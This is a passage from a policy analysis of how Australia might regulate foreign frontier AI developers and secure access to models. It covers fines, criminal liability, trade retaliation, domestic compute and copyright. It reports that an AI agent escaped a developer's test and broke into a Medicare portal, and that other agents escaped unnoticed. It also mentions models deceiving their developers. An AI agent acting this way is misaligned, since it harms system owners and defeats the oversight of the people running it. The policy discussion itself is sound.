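The government doesn't appear to have responded to the final report by early December. It took until April 2026 to respond to the November 2024 Senate report. A similar delay would put this response in 2028, well after the AI Standards are due in parliament.

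### How a rule can reach a foreign company

An Australian court can rule against a foreign company that does business in Australia. In 2016 the Federal Court fined Valve, the American company behind the Steam video game store, A$3 million for misleading its Australian customers about refunds. Valve had no office in Australia, and it lost its appeals.

Collecting a fine from a company that refuses to pay is harder. American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines. California's law on recognising foreign judgments excludes them, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. The Australian regulator would therefore need to be able to seize the company's assets in Australia or take away something else it wanted to keep.

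Without either, an order may achieve little. In 2021 Australia's privacy commissioner ordered Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, to stop collecting images of Australians' faces and delete those it had. The commissioner's office stopped pursuing the company in 2024, without public confirmation that Clearview had complied.

The government has four main ways to put pressure on a developer:

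| Source of pressure | What the developer could lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | All its Australian customers | Those customers lose the service too |
| Government purchasing | Government contracts | No effect on a company that doesn't want them |
| A required local subsidiary | Money and staff within a court's reach | The parent company can keep it almost empty |
| Data-centre and training approvals | Time and money on a planned project | No effect on a company that builds nothing |

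Market access is the strongest leverage over a foreign developer, but the government would find it hard to use. If the regulator banned a developer, Australian banks and hospitals would lose its models overnight, as users of Fable 5 did in June when the US government cut them off. A developer could reasonably guess that no minister would do this over a late report. The regulator could more credibly threaten to block the developer's *next* model until the developer complied. Existing users would keep the models they had, while the developer's rivals would gain an advantage.

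A ban on new models would need help from the American companies that resell them. The regulator could order an app store or cloud company to stop offering a model in Australia, but individuals could still reach it by connecting through another country. Neither the ban nor such an order would work well on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Government contracts can take effect sooner because they don't need a new law. An agency could require a supplier to report any unauthorised access by its agents within 24 hours, wherever it happened, and to pay an agreed sum if it reported late. American courts are much more willing to enforce a contract debt than a foreign fine, provided the sum is a fair estimate of the loss rather than a punishment. The main difficulty is that agencies often buy AI inside other companies' products, so they have no contract with the developer.

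An Australian subsidiary gives the regulator someone to serve with legal papers. The European Union requires developers based elsewhere to appoint a representative within the EU, and Australia could do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced offices in Sydney, so the requirement wouldn't be burdensome. The law could also require each large developer to leave a deposit with an Australian bank, so that there is money to collect.

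The government is most enthusiastic about having models trained in Australia. Officials told the parliamentary committee that this would give the country "access and influence" with developers, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'*. ASD's Abigail Bradshaw said her agency was learning of escaped AI agents "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations", and suggested that companies could be required to give the government early access to new models. The committee's letter proposed making early access a condition of training in Australia, Xinhua reports.

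This approval condition applies only if a developer wants to train a frontier model in Australia. The government has the most bargaining power before construction starts, but that is also when ministers most want to win the project. Approval conditions are therefore useful alongside a general law, but they are a poor substitute for it.

### Rules in Europe, California and New York

Other governments already have laws on frontier AI, although Albanese calls Australia a "first mover". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only within those states, but most of the companies they cover are the ones Australia wants to regulate.

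| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers the strictest rules | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test | None | More than US$500 million for the main duties | More than US$500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
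| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million, then US$3 million for later violations |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

An operation here is a single calculation during training. Compute is easy to measure, and a company knows before training whether a model will exceed the threshold. But compute is an imperfect guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. A model below the threshold in 2027 could match one that was above it in 2025. Australia could start with a compute threshold and let the regulator extend the rules to a model that did badly in safety tests.

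For a company with worldwide revenue of A$50 billion, the maximum European fine would be A$1.5 billion, about a thousand times California's.

Copying California's incident rule wouldn't have solved the Medicare problem. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the breach, nearly twice California's 15-day limit, but the breach probably wasn't an incident under that law. The law's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, along with models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The European code comes closer to covering the breach because it includes serious cyber security breaches, though a company could argue that a break-in at a statistics website wasn't serious.

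### When leaving would be cheaper

The right size for an Australian fine depends partly on how much a developer earns in Australia. Suppose a company has worldwide revenue of A$50 billion, including A$1 billion from Australia. After the cost of serving its Australian customers, it keeps A$300 million a year. Complying with the Australian rules costs A$50 million a year. These figures are invented.

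If the company ignores the rules, it saves the A$50 million but has a 50% chance each year of getting the maximum fine. The table compares four possible maximum fines.

| Highest fine | Amount | Expected cost per year | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's US$1 million | A$1.4 million | A$0.7 million | Ignore the rules |
| 3% of Australian revenue | A$30 million | A$15 million | Ignore the rules |
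| Same as Australia's under-16 social media ban | A$49.5 million | A$25 million | Ignore the rules |
| 3% of worldwide revenue | A$1.5 billion | A$750 million | Comply |

A fine has to exceed A$100 million before complying is cheaper than paying it. In this case, a fine set as a percentage of Australian revenue would be far too small to change what the company does.

The company keeps A$250 million a year if it complies, so it has no reason to leave unless compliance costs more than A$300 million or it expects fines even when it tries to obey. Fines are a real concern because the maximum is A$1.5 billion. If the company thought it had more than a one-in-six chance each year of getting that fine for an honest mistake, leaving would be cheaper. Parliament can reduce that fear by defining incidents clearly and reserving the highest fines for deliberate or repeated breaches.

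A small developer might leave the Australian market regardless of the size of the fine. If it made only A$3 million a year in profit from Australia before compliance costs of A$5 million, it would lose money by staying. A revenue threshold would exempt such a developer, but a small company can still publish a dangerous model.

A developer might also accept a loss in Australia to discourage larger countries from copying its law. In 2021 Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia over a law on paying for news, but stayed. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week over the same law and restored it after the government agreed to amendments. These cases suggest that a large company is more likely to withdraw part of its service as a bargaining tool than to leave the country.

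### Testing the "failure to prevent" offence

The Rapid Review suggested two uses of criminal law, and the government has agreed to consider both. The first would punish "egregious regulatory non-compliance" (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). The second is the "failure to prevent" offence, which depends on whether a model "engages in harmful conduct" and whether its developer took reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

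Australia already has a similar offence for bribery. Under a law in force since September 2024, a company can be guilty if an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for its benefit, even if its directors didn't know about the bribe. The company has a defence if it can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. This approach suits AI because a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm.

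In a case like the Medicare breach, the court would have to decide whether the harm was serious enough and whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps. Xinhua reports that the company has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model misuses the internet. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI should have done this before June 2026, and OpenAI could answer that nobody had seen this kind of break-in before. That defence would be weaker for a company that made the same mistake in 2027. The law would probably not apply to the June breach, since parliament rarely makes new crimes retrospective.

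The offence works less well if the developer isn't the one who could have prevented the harm. Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent permission to delete patient records, and the agent deletes the wrong ones. Greg Sadler, quoted by Australians for AI Safety, argues that the law should match each risk to whoever can best manage it. On that principle, the developer should be responsible if the agent exceeded its permissions, and the hospital if those permissions were too broad.

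The offence is also difficult to apply to open-weight models. If a criminal strips the safeguards from a published model and uses it to attack a water utility, it is unclear whether the model or the criminal has engaged in the harmful conduct. If the model has, the developer's only reasonable step may have been not to publish it, so the offence could effectively ban powerful open-weight models. Parliament should decide that question openly rather than leave it to the first trial.

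Much also depends on who bears the burden of proof, because most of the evidence would be in a developer's records in California. If prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company's precautions were inadequate, they would need American help to get those records. If the company had to prove that its precautions were reasonable, as in the bribery law, it would have good reason to keep careful records and produce them.

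The offence would be most useful against gross negligence, such as releasing an agent that had already broken into outside systems during testing. A convicted company could lose government contracts in several countries, although a criminal fine is no easier to collect abroad than a civil one. A regulator's fine would be quicker for late reports and missing documents.

### Objections from the industry

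Developers oppose only part of the plan. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the committee that the company would support mandatory incident reporting. OpenAI had already promised to report such incidents, so the rule would require little extra work from it and would also bind its rivals. Developers would have to do more under a rule requiring independent evaluation.

The companies could also complain about the process. Government sources wouldn't confirm whether they had been consulted before cabinet agreed to the plan that morning, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. The government still has time to consult them, since almost all the detail is undecided.

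HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* raises the possibility that threatening executives with prison would discourage investment in data centres. The published wording of the offence targets companies, so this fear may be premature. A developer couldn't escape the rules by building elsewhere if it still served Australian customers. But it might prefer renting a data centre to owning one, because a court can seize a building more easily than a lease.

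### The risk of American retaliation

The US government could object even if the companies did not. Trump threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules in 2025, and in September 2026 he rejected new federal rules on AI. Such pressure can work. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that an emergency-powers law doesn't authorise the president to impose tariffs. But Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 still allows tariffs against a country whose policies the US government finds unreasonable or discriminatory towards American business. Section 301 normally requires an investigation first, which would give Australia some time to negotiate.

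Australia sells very roughly A$25 billion of goods a year to the United States. An extra 10% tariff on all of them would come to about A$2.5 billion a year if sales didn't change. American importers would pay it at the border, but Australian exporters would bear part of the cost through lower prices or lost sales. The exporters' part could exceed the largest fine in the example above, and much of it would fall on beef farmers, who have nothing to do with AI.

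Australia has gone ahead with rules on American technology companies before. Its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect in December 2025, after Trump's threat. The threat didn't stop that ban, but an AI law could still draw retaliation.

The government can reduce the risk by drafting the law carefully. Nearly all the companies covered at first would be American, but the law would be harder to call discriminatory if its threshold also covered the largest Chinese developers. Australia can also point out that leading American companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House in September on internal risk controls and external audits. If the Australian law required much the same, companies would only have to do what they had already promised.

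### How much to copy from foreign laws

The strongest argument for copying foreign rules is that it makes compliance cheaper. A developer that already publishes a safety framework for California and the European Union could send Australia the same document for almost nothing. In the example above, that might reduce the compliance cost from A$50 million to A$5 million, and a fine of A$10 million would then be enough to make complying cheaper than paying the fine. The committee also recommends following international standards where appropriate.

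A country that provides little of a developer's revenue gets more from copying rules the developer already knows than from writing its own. Copying also makes it harder for Washington to argue that Australia has singled out American companies, although Trump dislikes the European rules too.

But foreign laws protect foreign interests first. A report to California's emergency services office need not reach the Australian government, and a European regulator has no duty to warn Services Australia. California or the European Union could also weaken a rule without asking Australia. If Australian law applied whatever the foreign rule currently said, Australia's protection would weaken as soon as the foreign change took effect.

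Australia could accept foreign safety frameworks and test results where they cover the same models, but write its own rule for incidents. A developer whose agent entered an Australian system without permission would have to warn the owner and ASD within 72 hours of finding out, even if it knew little more than the computer's address. New York's law has the same time limit, so developers will already need staff who can meet it.

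## Choosing between bargaining for access, building at home and joining other middle powers

A safety law can make foreign models less dangerous, but it doesn't oblige anyone to supply them. Australia could try to secure its supply by negotiating better terms with the United States, building more AI of its own, or working with other middle powers, which are countries with some international influence but far less than the United States or China.

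| | Bargain for access | Build at home | Join other middle powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little cash, but concessions on minerals, land and power | A$4.5–5 billion over five years in one detailed proposal | Shared, but still large if members build anything |
| Time | Months to sign a deal, years to gain bargaining strength | Several years | Months for a joint statement, years for shared computing |
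| Protects against | Late, dearer or restricted access | Loss of foreign services, for tasks a weaker model can do | The weakness of negotiating alone |
| How it fails | Washington ignores or suspends the deal | The models fall behind, or chip supplies stop | Members make separate deals with Washington |

### Managed dependence

Merchant made the fullest case for the first strategy, managed dependence, in an August 2026 report for the United States Studies Centre. Australia would accept relying on foreign AI but negotiate terms that make its access harder to cut off. Merchant wants Australia to negotiate with three groups for the same models Americans get, without extra restrictions, and for enough American-run computing inside Australia to do sensitive work.

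| Agreement with | What Merchant wants from it | What it couldn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The US government | An exemption from export controls on frontier models, in a deal that doesn't depend on trade disputes | A change of policy in Washington |
| Frontier developers | Timely access to new models, a price ceiling, and copies on classified government systems | A US order that overrides the contract |
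| Cloud companies | Promises on capacity, continuity and price, in return for planning approval and grid connections | A US order, or a worldwide chip shortage |

Australia would need all three agreements because each covers a different failure. An exemption from export controls might have kept Fable 5 running in June, but a contract with Anthropic would not have, since the company couldn't lawfully serve Australians. The precedent Merchant cites is the American certification of Australia's military export controls, which Australia got by restricting its own researchers. An exemption for AI would probably require a similar concession, such as checking which foreign citizens use frontier models in Australia.

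A separate United States Studies Centre commentary proposes something more modest, either priority for trusted allies or a tiered system in which only security agencies and vetted organisations can use the most powerful models. Washington could accept this more easily than full parity, which would let any Australian customer use whatever an American customer can. Britain was reportedly already lobbying for a list of approved countries. But Dean Ball, a former adviser on Trump's AI strategy, expects American licensing to be informal and inconsistent. If he is right, Australia's place on such a list may depend on which American official handles its request.

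### What Australia has signed so far

In October 2025 Trump and Albanese agreed to "develop and launch" a Technology Prosperity Deal, with joint initiatives on AI, quantum and other technologies, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Australia and the US had apparently not signed one by early December 2026, but Britain, Japan and South Korea already had deals by the end of October 2025. Sweden followed in May 2026, according to Jamison's *US, Sweden Ink Technology Prosperity Deal to Boost Innovation* (2026), and Finland on 29 October, according to MeriTalk's *US, Finland Sign Technology, Critical Minerals Agreements*.

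Australia may not have missed much. The Finnish agreement is non-binding and commits neither country to spending money. The same is true of the British one, according to Akin's *Memorandum Of Understanding Between The Government Of The United States Of America* (2025). The US government suspended the British agreement in December 2025 during a trade dispute, which is why Merchant wants Australia's to stand alone. The June 2026 order is even stronger evidence, because it covered the citizens of Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, all of which had already signed.

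Japan's deal with the United States has led to practical cooperation. The two governments are combining Japanese robotics with American AI models, and Japan plans to match a US$20 million American contribution to spreading trusted AI in the region, according to IANS's *US, Japan deepen technology partnership*. This cooperation is useful for research and diplomacy, but it doesn't guarantee Japan access to a frontier model.

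Australia has signed memoranda with two companies. In the *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), dated 1 April, Anthropic agreed to technical exchanges with AISI, research on AI's economic effects and help with forecasting infrastructure needs. Anthropic (2026) also announced A$3 million in partnerships with Australian research institutions. The memorandum has no legal effect and contains no promise to supply any model, so Anthropic broke no commitment to Australia when it withdrew Fable 5 ten weeks later.

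Microsoft signed the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026) on 23 April. The company agreed to keep investing in Australian computing, beyond the A$5 billion announced in 2023, and to work with AISI to study how people become emotionally dependent on chatbots. The memorandum has no legal effect.

Microsoft's spending plan matters more. Microsoft says it is investing A$25 billion and intends to expand its Australian computing footprint by more than 140% by the end of 2029. The new capacity would help in a shortage, but the memorandum doesn't reserve any of it for Australian hospitals or banks. Companies can also change such plans. Google reportedly paused a A$20 billion Australian commitment over tax concerns, according to Business News Australia's *Microsoft pledges a $25b investment on Australian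 data centre and AI buildout*.

The newest agreement is a declaration on AI supply chains that Australia, the United States and eight other countries signed on 15 November under an American initiative called Pax Silica. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) lists five proposed areas of work:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation;
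- adoption of advanced AI;
- cooperation across the supply chain;
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs;
- AI security and resilience.

Guaranteed access to models is not on the list. American officials could also cite the first item against Australia's mandatory AI Standards.

Two days later the leaders of the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) announced an AI programme for the Indo-Pacific worth more than US$85 million, according to Head Topics' *Trump Unveils AI and Defense Deals With Australia at 2026 Quad Summit* (2026). The programme's value is less than 1% of Microsoft's plan for Australia alone.

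### Three assets to bargain with

Merchant argues that an asset gives Australia bargaining power if it is critical to AI, hard to replace and scarce. Merchant says none of the three candidate assets yet gives Australia the leverage it needs. The table applies the same tests, but splits the minerals into two groups and rates some assets lower than Merchant does.

| Asset | Critical to AI? | Hard to replace? | Scarce? |
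|---|---|---|---|
| Processed gallium | Partly, in power and optical components | Yes, for several years | Not yet, at 32% of projected supply outside China |
| Neodymium and praseodymium, two rare earths | Partly, in magnets for data-centre equipment | Yes, for several years | Yes, at about 68% |
| Sites for training data centres | Yes | No, other countries have land and power | Not yet |
| Security testing | Yes | Partly, since the US has its own testers | Only for classified work |

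The United States needs refined minerals more than raw ore, because China does most of the refining. China produces about 98% of the world's gallium, and in December 2024 it banned exports to the United States. The American company Alcoa plans to extract up to 100 tonnes of gallium a year at its Wagerup alumina refinery in Western Australia, with support from the US and Japanese governments. Merchant estimates that a second plant, at Alcoa's Pinjarra refinery, would raise Australia's share of gallium supply outside China from 32% to 55%.

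Those percentages imply that Pinjarra would add about 160 tonnes. If another country then built a plant the size of Wagerup, Australia's share would drop to about 45%. This could easily happen, since gallium is a by-product of refining alumina and many countries have alumina refineries. The figures also hold only if every announced project opens on time and runs at full capacity. Pinjarra depends on approval for more mining at Huntly, where Alcoa clears forest near dams that supply Perth, so gaining this bargaining strength would harm the environment.

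Australia's position in rare earths is stronger. CSIS's *Unpacking the U.S.-Australia Critical Minerals Framework Agreement* calls Australia America's most important partner in countering China's dominance. But the 68% share includes Australian-owned production abroad, such as Lynas's refinery in Malaysia, and Canberra doesn't control Malaysia's export policy.

Australia has already traded part of this asset. The minerals framework of October 2025 committed the US and Australian governments to at least US$1 billion in financing within six months and to work on price floors, according to the IEA's *US-Australia Framework for Securing of Supply in the Mining and Processing*. Merchant thinks minerals helped get the technology deal onto the agenda at the meeting where the two governments signed the framework, but Australia is still waiting for that deal.

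Data centres that only run finished models won't set Australia apart. By Merchant's count, American hyperscalers have disclosed commitments of US$36.2 billion in India and US$18.1 billion in Japan, against US$16.5 billion in Australia. Merchant therefore wants Australia to host the training of new models. New data centres in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection, while Australia has land, sunshine and Washington's trust. Canada also has land and Washington's trust, and its hydroelectric power, unlike solar, is available at night. The United Arab Emirates, which isn't a Five Eyes member, is already building a very large campus with American AI companies, so Washington may care less about a close alliance than Merchant assumes.

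For security testing, Australia's intelligence links help more than its small AISI budget does. Britain has the same links and many more testers.

### Should Australia threaten to withhold them?

Merchant opposes using threats to bargain for access. The United States values Australian minerals and sites because it trusts Australia not to withhold them, whereas a rival such as China gains power by being willing to stop supplies. Even one threat would give American buyers a reason to pay for alternatives. Merchant prefers "cooperative leverage", in which Australia makes itself so useful that Washington wants to keep it well supplied.

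The practical case against threatening to stop gallium exports is even stronger. American factories could use their stocks for months, whereas Washington could cut off Australian users within hours. The governments that paid for the Wagerup plant would probably also have contracts for its gallium. A full year's output would be worth only US$100 million at an assumed price of US$1,000 a kilogram, so the United States could afford to outbid other buyers for replacement gallium.

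But being useful to the US may not gain a country much if it cannot refuse to cooperate. Australia already hosted Pine Gap and belonged to AUKUS in June, but the US order still covered Australians. Threats can work for a country with enough market power. In 2025 Washington agreed to lower some tariffs on China in a truce that also suspended new Chinese controls on rare earths.

Merchant's own plan applies mild pressure by giving hyperscalers planning and grid approvals only if they make commitments on access. Australia could do the same with Washington, honouring every existing contract but withholding new favours, such as money for Pinjarra or fast approval for training sites, until it has written terms on AI. This is ordinary negotiation and wouldn't make Australia an unreliable supplier, but it works only if ministers haven't already announced the favours.

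### Building AI at home

Supporters of building at home want Australians to own more of the technology. ATSE (2026), the academy for technology and engineering, calls for Australian-owned infrastructure, models and datasets. According to Merchant, the most detailed proposal is to spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years on "AI factories", government-owned computing centres for developing AI.

Merchant compares this with an estimate of around US$500 billion for frontier development. At about A$1.40 to the US dollar, that is A$700 billion, or nearly a quarter of Australia's annual GDP. A$5 billion would cover 0.7% of it. The United States Studies Centre commentary uses a much lower figure, a forecast that training one frontier model will cost more than US$1 billion by 2027. At that price, A$5 billion could pay for three training runs.

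The estimates differ so much because some cover only a single training run, which uses chips for a few months, while others include a frontier company's spending on data centres, researchers, failed experiments and the next model. OpenAI's research and development spending of US$19 billion in 2025 is a useful middle figure. Funding for the AI factories, spread over five years, would be A$1 billion a year, enough to cover about two weeks of that spending.

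Other countries' experience supports this pessimism. France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested in their own AI, but none has matched the leading American or Chinese models, according to the United States Studies Centre. Merchant adds that Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are falling further behind and turning to business services. A new kind of AI that needs less computing might change this, but the companies with the most computing could probably still use it better than Australia could.

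The AI factories still have uses. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI used about 7,000 chips to search its old records, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. At that price, A$1 billion a year would rent about 27,000 chips, too few to compete at the frontier but plenty for university research, adapting open-weight models and running a fallback during a cut-off. A hospital that lost its foreign model would rather have one from last year than none, though Merchant says sub-frontier AI answers "no strategic need". Piper Alderman reports that the parliamentary committee on AI recommended support for adapting open-weight models.

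The Australian Academy of Science argues that Australian scientists need public computing to work on bushfires, the Great Barrier Reef and an ageing, scattered population, because these are not priorities for foreign AI companies. It also argues that research strength would make Australia a better partner when it negotiates for access. The Academy welcomed the committee's idea of reserving some data-centre capacity for public use, but considers it too little and also wants a costed national plan.

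The Academy's proposed 2.5% levy on AI and data-centre companies would raise A$250 million from A$10 billion of annual revenue. It would have to cover A$40 billion of annual revenue to fund something as large as the AI factories. Companies might pass the levy on to their customers, so a data centre's tenants could end up paying twice, once on their own revenue and again through their rent.

The bigger difficulty is that a tax on the revenue of mostly American technology companies resembles the taxes Trump has attacked, including the one Canada dropped. The government could avoid a fight with him by funding the computers from the ordinary budget, or by requiring data centres to reserve capacity as a condition of approval.

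### Joining other middle powers

Canada, the European Union, Japan and South Korea have economies that together are nearly as large as the American one. They also control parts of the supply chain that the United States can't quickly replace:

- The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.
- South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.
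- Japan supplies many of the chemicals and silicon wafers for chip factories, along with industrial robots.
- Canada has hydroelectric power, minerals and a strong group of AI researchers.

Australia could contribute minerals and land to the group. In principle, its members could build a frontier model together. But if they split the estimated US$500 billion cost in proportion to the size of their economies, Australia's share would be about 7%, or roughly A$47 billion, more than nine times the cost of the AI factories proposal. They would also have to agree on where to put the data centres and who could use the model. They could build a shared open-weight model for public services much sooner, perhaps starting from Switzerland's Apertus, and keep copies in every member country.

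The Strategist's *As China's AI industry grows, Australia must support its own* (2025) accepted that Australia can't build every part of an AI system alone and suggested developing open models and secure computing with allies through AUKUS and the Quad. But the United States belongs to both groups, so this would reduce dependence on China without protecting Australia against an order from Washington.

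A joint threat by the middle powers to restrict supplies would be far stronger than one by Australia alone, but they have little desire to make it. Japan, South Korea and Australia have all signed the Pax Silica declaration. The European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were expected to follow, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Each country can hope that Washington will treat it better if it cooperates while the others complain.

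Safety is a more promising subject for joint action, because the members don't have to divide up chips or money. In September 2026 Albanese signed a statement on the risks of frontier AI with the leaders of Finland, Norway, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission. The statement called for AI to stay under human control, according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*. Information Age does not list Japan or South Korea among the signatories.

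A statement alone would require nothing of developers, so the group would need specific demands. It could borrow some from the British parliamentary committee covered by the Society for Computers & Law, which wants independent checks of safety claims, reports of near misses, and a regulator able to pause dangerous training and tests. The group could also demand that developers warn any member whose systems their agents enter, and give defenders in all member countries simultaneous access to restricted cyber models.

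Developers would find those demands harder to ignore if several countries made them together. In the earlier invented example, a developer earned A$1 billion of its A$50 billion revenue in Australia. If a coalition accounted for A$15 billion, the company would lose 30% of its revenue by leaving those countries, compared with 2% if it left only Australia. But the members would have to enforce the same rule on the same day, which requires laws in each country.

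Cooperation on testing can start without new laws. Australia and Canada signed a memorandum between their safety institutes in March 2026 (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, 2026). The two institutes' combined annual budget is about A$18.5 million, a seventh of the British institute's, so they would gain most by dividing up the work.

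### Local training and the copyright dispute

Both Merchant and the parliamentary committee want frontier models trained in Australia, and Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee would impose conditions on the companies. Training a model usually involves copying the works it learns from. Australian copyright law has no broad exception like American "fair use", so a company that copied books and songs in Sydney could face claims that would be weaker in Texas. Merchant considers a copyright scheme necessary but leaves its design to others.

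The government has sent mixed signals on AI training. In 2025 it ruled out letting AI companies train on protected works without permission or payment, and in July 2026 Albanese promised that creators would keep control. But in September, ABC News revealed consultation papers with options for an opt-out system, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie muzyczne hity bezpłatną karmą AI w Australii?*. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) also reported that Labor was considering allowing training on local content.

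Under an opt-out system, a songwriter would have to find each place a song appears online and object to its use. Australian artists started the "Not AI's to Take" campaign, with support from Elton John. Poland's recording industry joined the protest because an Australian exception would also let companies training AI in Australia use music from other countries.

The parliamentary committee wants companies to negotiate a commercial deal when they can easily identify and reach the owner of a work. Because that suits record companies better than poets, small creators could be covered by a scheme like the one Australian schools already use for much of their copying, in which they pay a collecting society that distributes the money to authors.

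If a developer paid A$100 for each of a million Australian works, a large company could afford the A$100 million bill, which is about 7% of the cost of a US$1 billion training run. But if Australian works were 1% of the training material and every country charged the same rate, the company would owe A$10 billion. Developers may resist even a modest Australian payment because they fear the precedent.

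Local training may also bring Australia little influence. A developer can copy the finished weights to the United States and run the model there. The data centre would remain in Australia, but a US order could stop Australians from using models trained there. If Australia settles the copyright dispute to attract training, it should get something lasting in return, such as early testing of every model trained in the country and a copy of each in a secure Australian facility. Washington would have to approve the copies.

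Hosting would bring new dangers too. Foreign spies would have more reason to recruit Australian data-centre staff to steal the weights, and a training site would be a more attractive military target than an ordinary data centre. The risk of escaped agents would change less, since the agent that broke into the Medicare portal came from a test abroad. Australian inspectors could at least inspect a site in Australia.

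### Does more access make Australia safer?

Access to the best models helps defenders who use them to find flaws before attackers do. The security benefit is less clear for a company that becomes unable to work without a model, though Merchant treats access as plainly good for security.

Suppose an electricity retailer expects to lose A$10 million a year to cyber attacks, and using a frontier model would cut that by 30%, saving A$3 million. The retailer also moves its billing and customer service onto the model. Each year there is a 10% chance that it loses access to the model for 18 days, which would cost it A$2 million a day. The expected cost of losing access is A$3.6 million a year, so the retailer is A$0.6 million a year worse off. With a tested fallback that prevents 90% of those losses, it is A$2.6 million a year better off, before the cost of the fallback.

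The figures are invented, but they illustrate why access and adoption need separate policies. Australia should want its cyber defenders to get new models early, even if nobody else does. It should be more willing to accept late access for ordinary businesses, and could require essential services to have a fallback before they rely on any model.

Merchant's aim of access "without restriction" is also risky for the most dangerous models. If thousands of Australian companies could use a cyber model without its usual filters, criminals would need to steal only one password to use it too. The tiered system in the United States Studies Centre commentary would give Australia most of the defensive benefit with much less risk.

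### Supporting limits on dangerous development

In September, Albanese called for the United States and China to agree on an AI pact similar to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Australia can't make either country sign, but it has helped with such agreements before. When negotiations on a nuclear test ban stalled in Geneva in 1996, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. That treaty still hasn't entered into force, partly because the United States and China never ratified it.

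An AI pact would be harder to verify than a nuclear one, under which inspectors can weigh uranium. Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much electricity, but nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the chips' records, and developers would worry about exposing trade secrets.

Australia could help solve this problem by testing inspection methods at its own data centres. AISI and its British and Canadian partners could try to work out what a cooperating data centre was doing, while the operator tried to hide a training run from them. The results would help negotiators even if no pact followed for years.

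Plans to host frontier training in Australia conflict with the statement Albanese signed, which warned that efforts to contain AI's risks were falling behind its development. A training hub would speed that development up. Australia has handled a similar conflict with uranium, which it exports only to countries that accept safeguards against its use in weapons. It could likewise host training only for developers that accept inspections and commit to stopping a run if the model passes an agreed danger threshold. Some developers would go elsewhere. If Australia drops these conditions to win them back, it will have little standing to ask Washington or Beijing for limits.

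### Dividing a limited budget

Bargaining requires the fewest resources, mainly officials' time, so Australia should do it first, while assuming that Washington may not keep its promises. Officials should seek terms that would have mattered in June: advance notice, continued use of models already installed, and early access for cyber defenders.

The next funding priority should be a fallback for essential services. At the price implied by OpenAI's search, 5,000 chips would cost about A$180 million a year. If a good open-weight model needed 16 chips and each copy could answer 50 requests at once, the 5,000 chips could handle about 15,000 requests at a time. That might cover the most urgent work of hospitals, power companies and federal agencies, but not the millions of Australians who use chatbots every day. Raising AISI's budget to A$25 million would cost another A$17.5 million. Together,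 the chips and the budget increase would cost about a fifth as much as the AI factories cost each year.

Research computing should compete with medical research and other public spending for the remaining money, because its value doesn't depend on matching OpenAI. The gallium plant at Pinjarra deserves public money only if it makes sense for defence and industry, since the improvement in AI access is too uncertain to justify it alone. The middle-power coalition needs diplomats and a few testers more than money, at least until its members agree to build something together.
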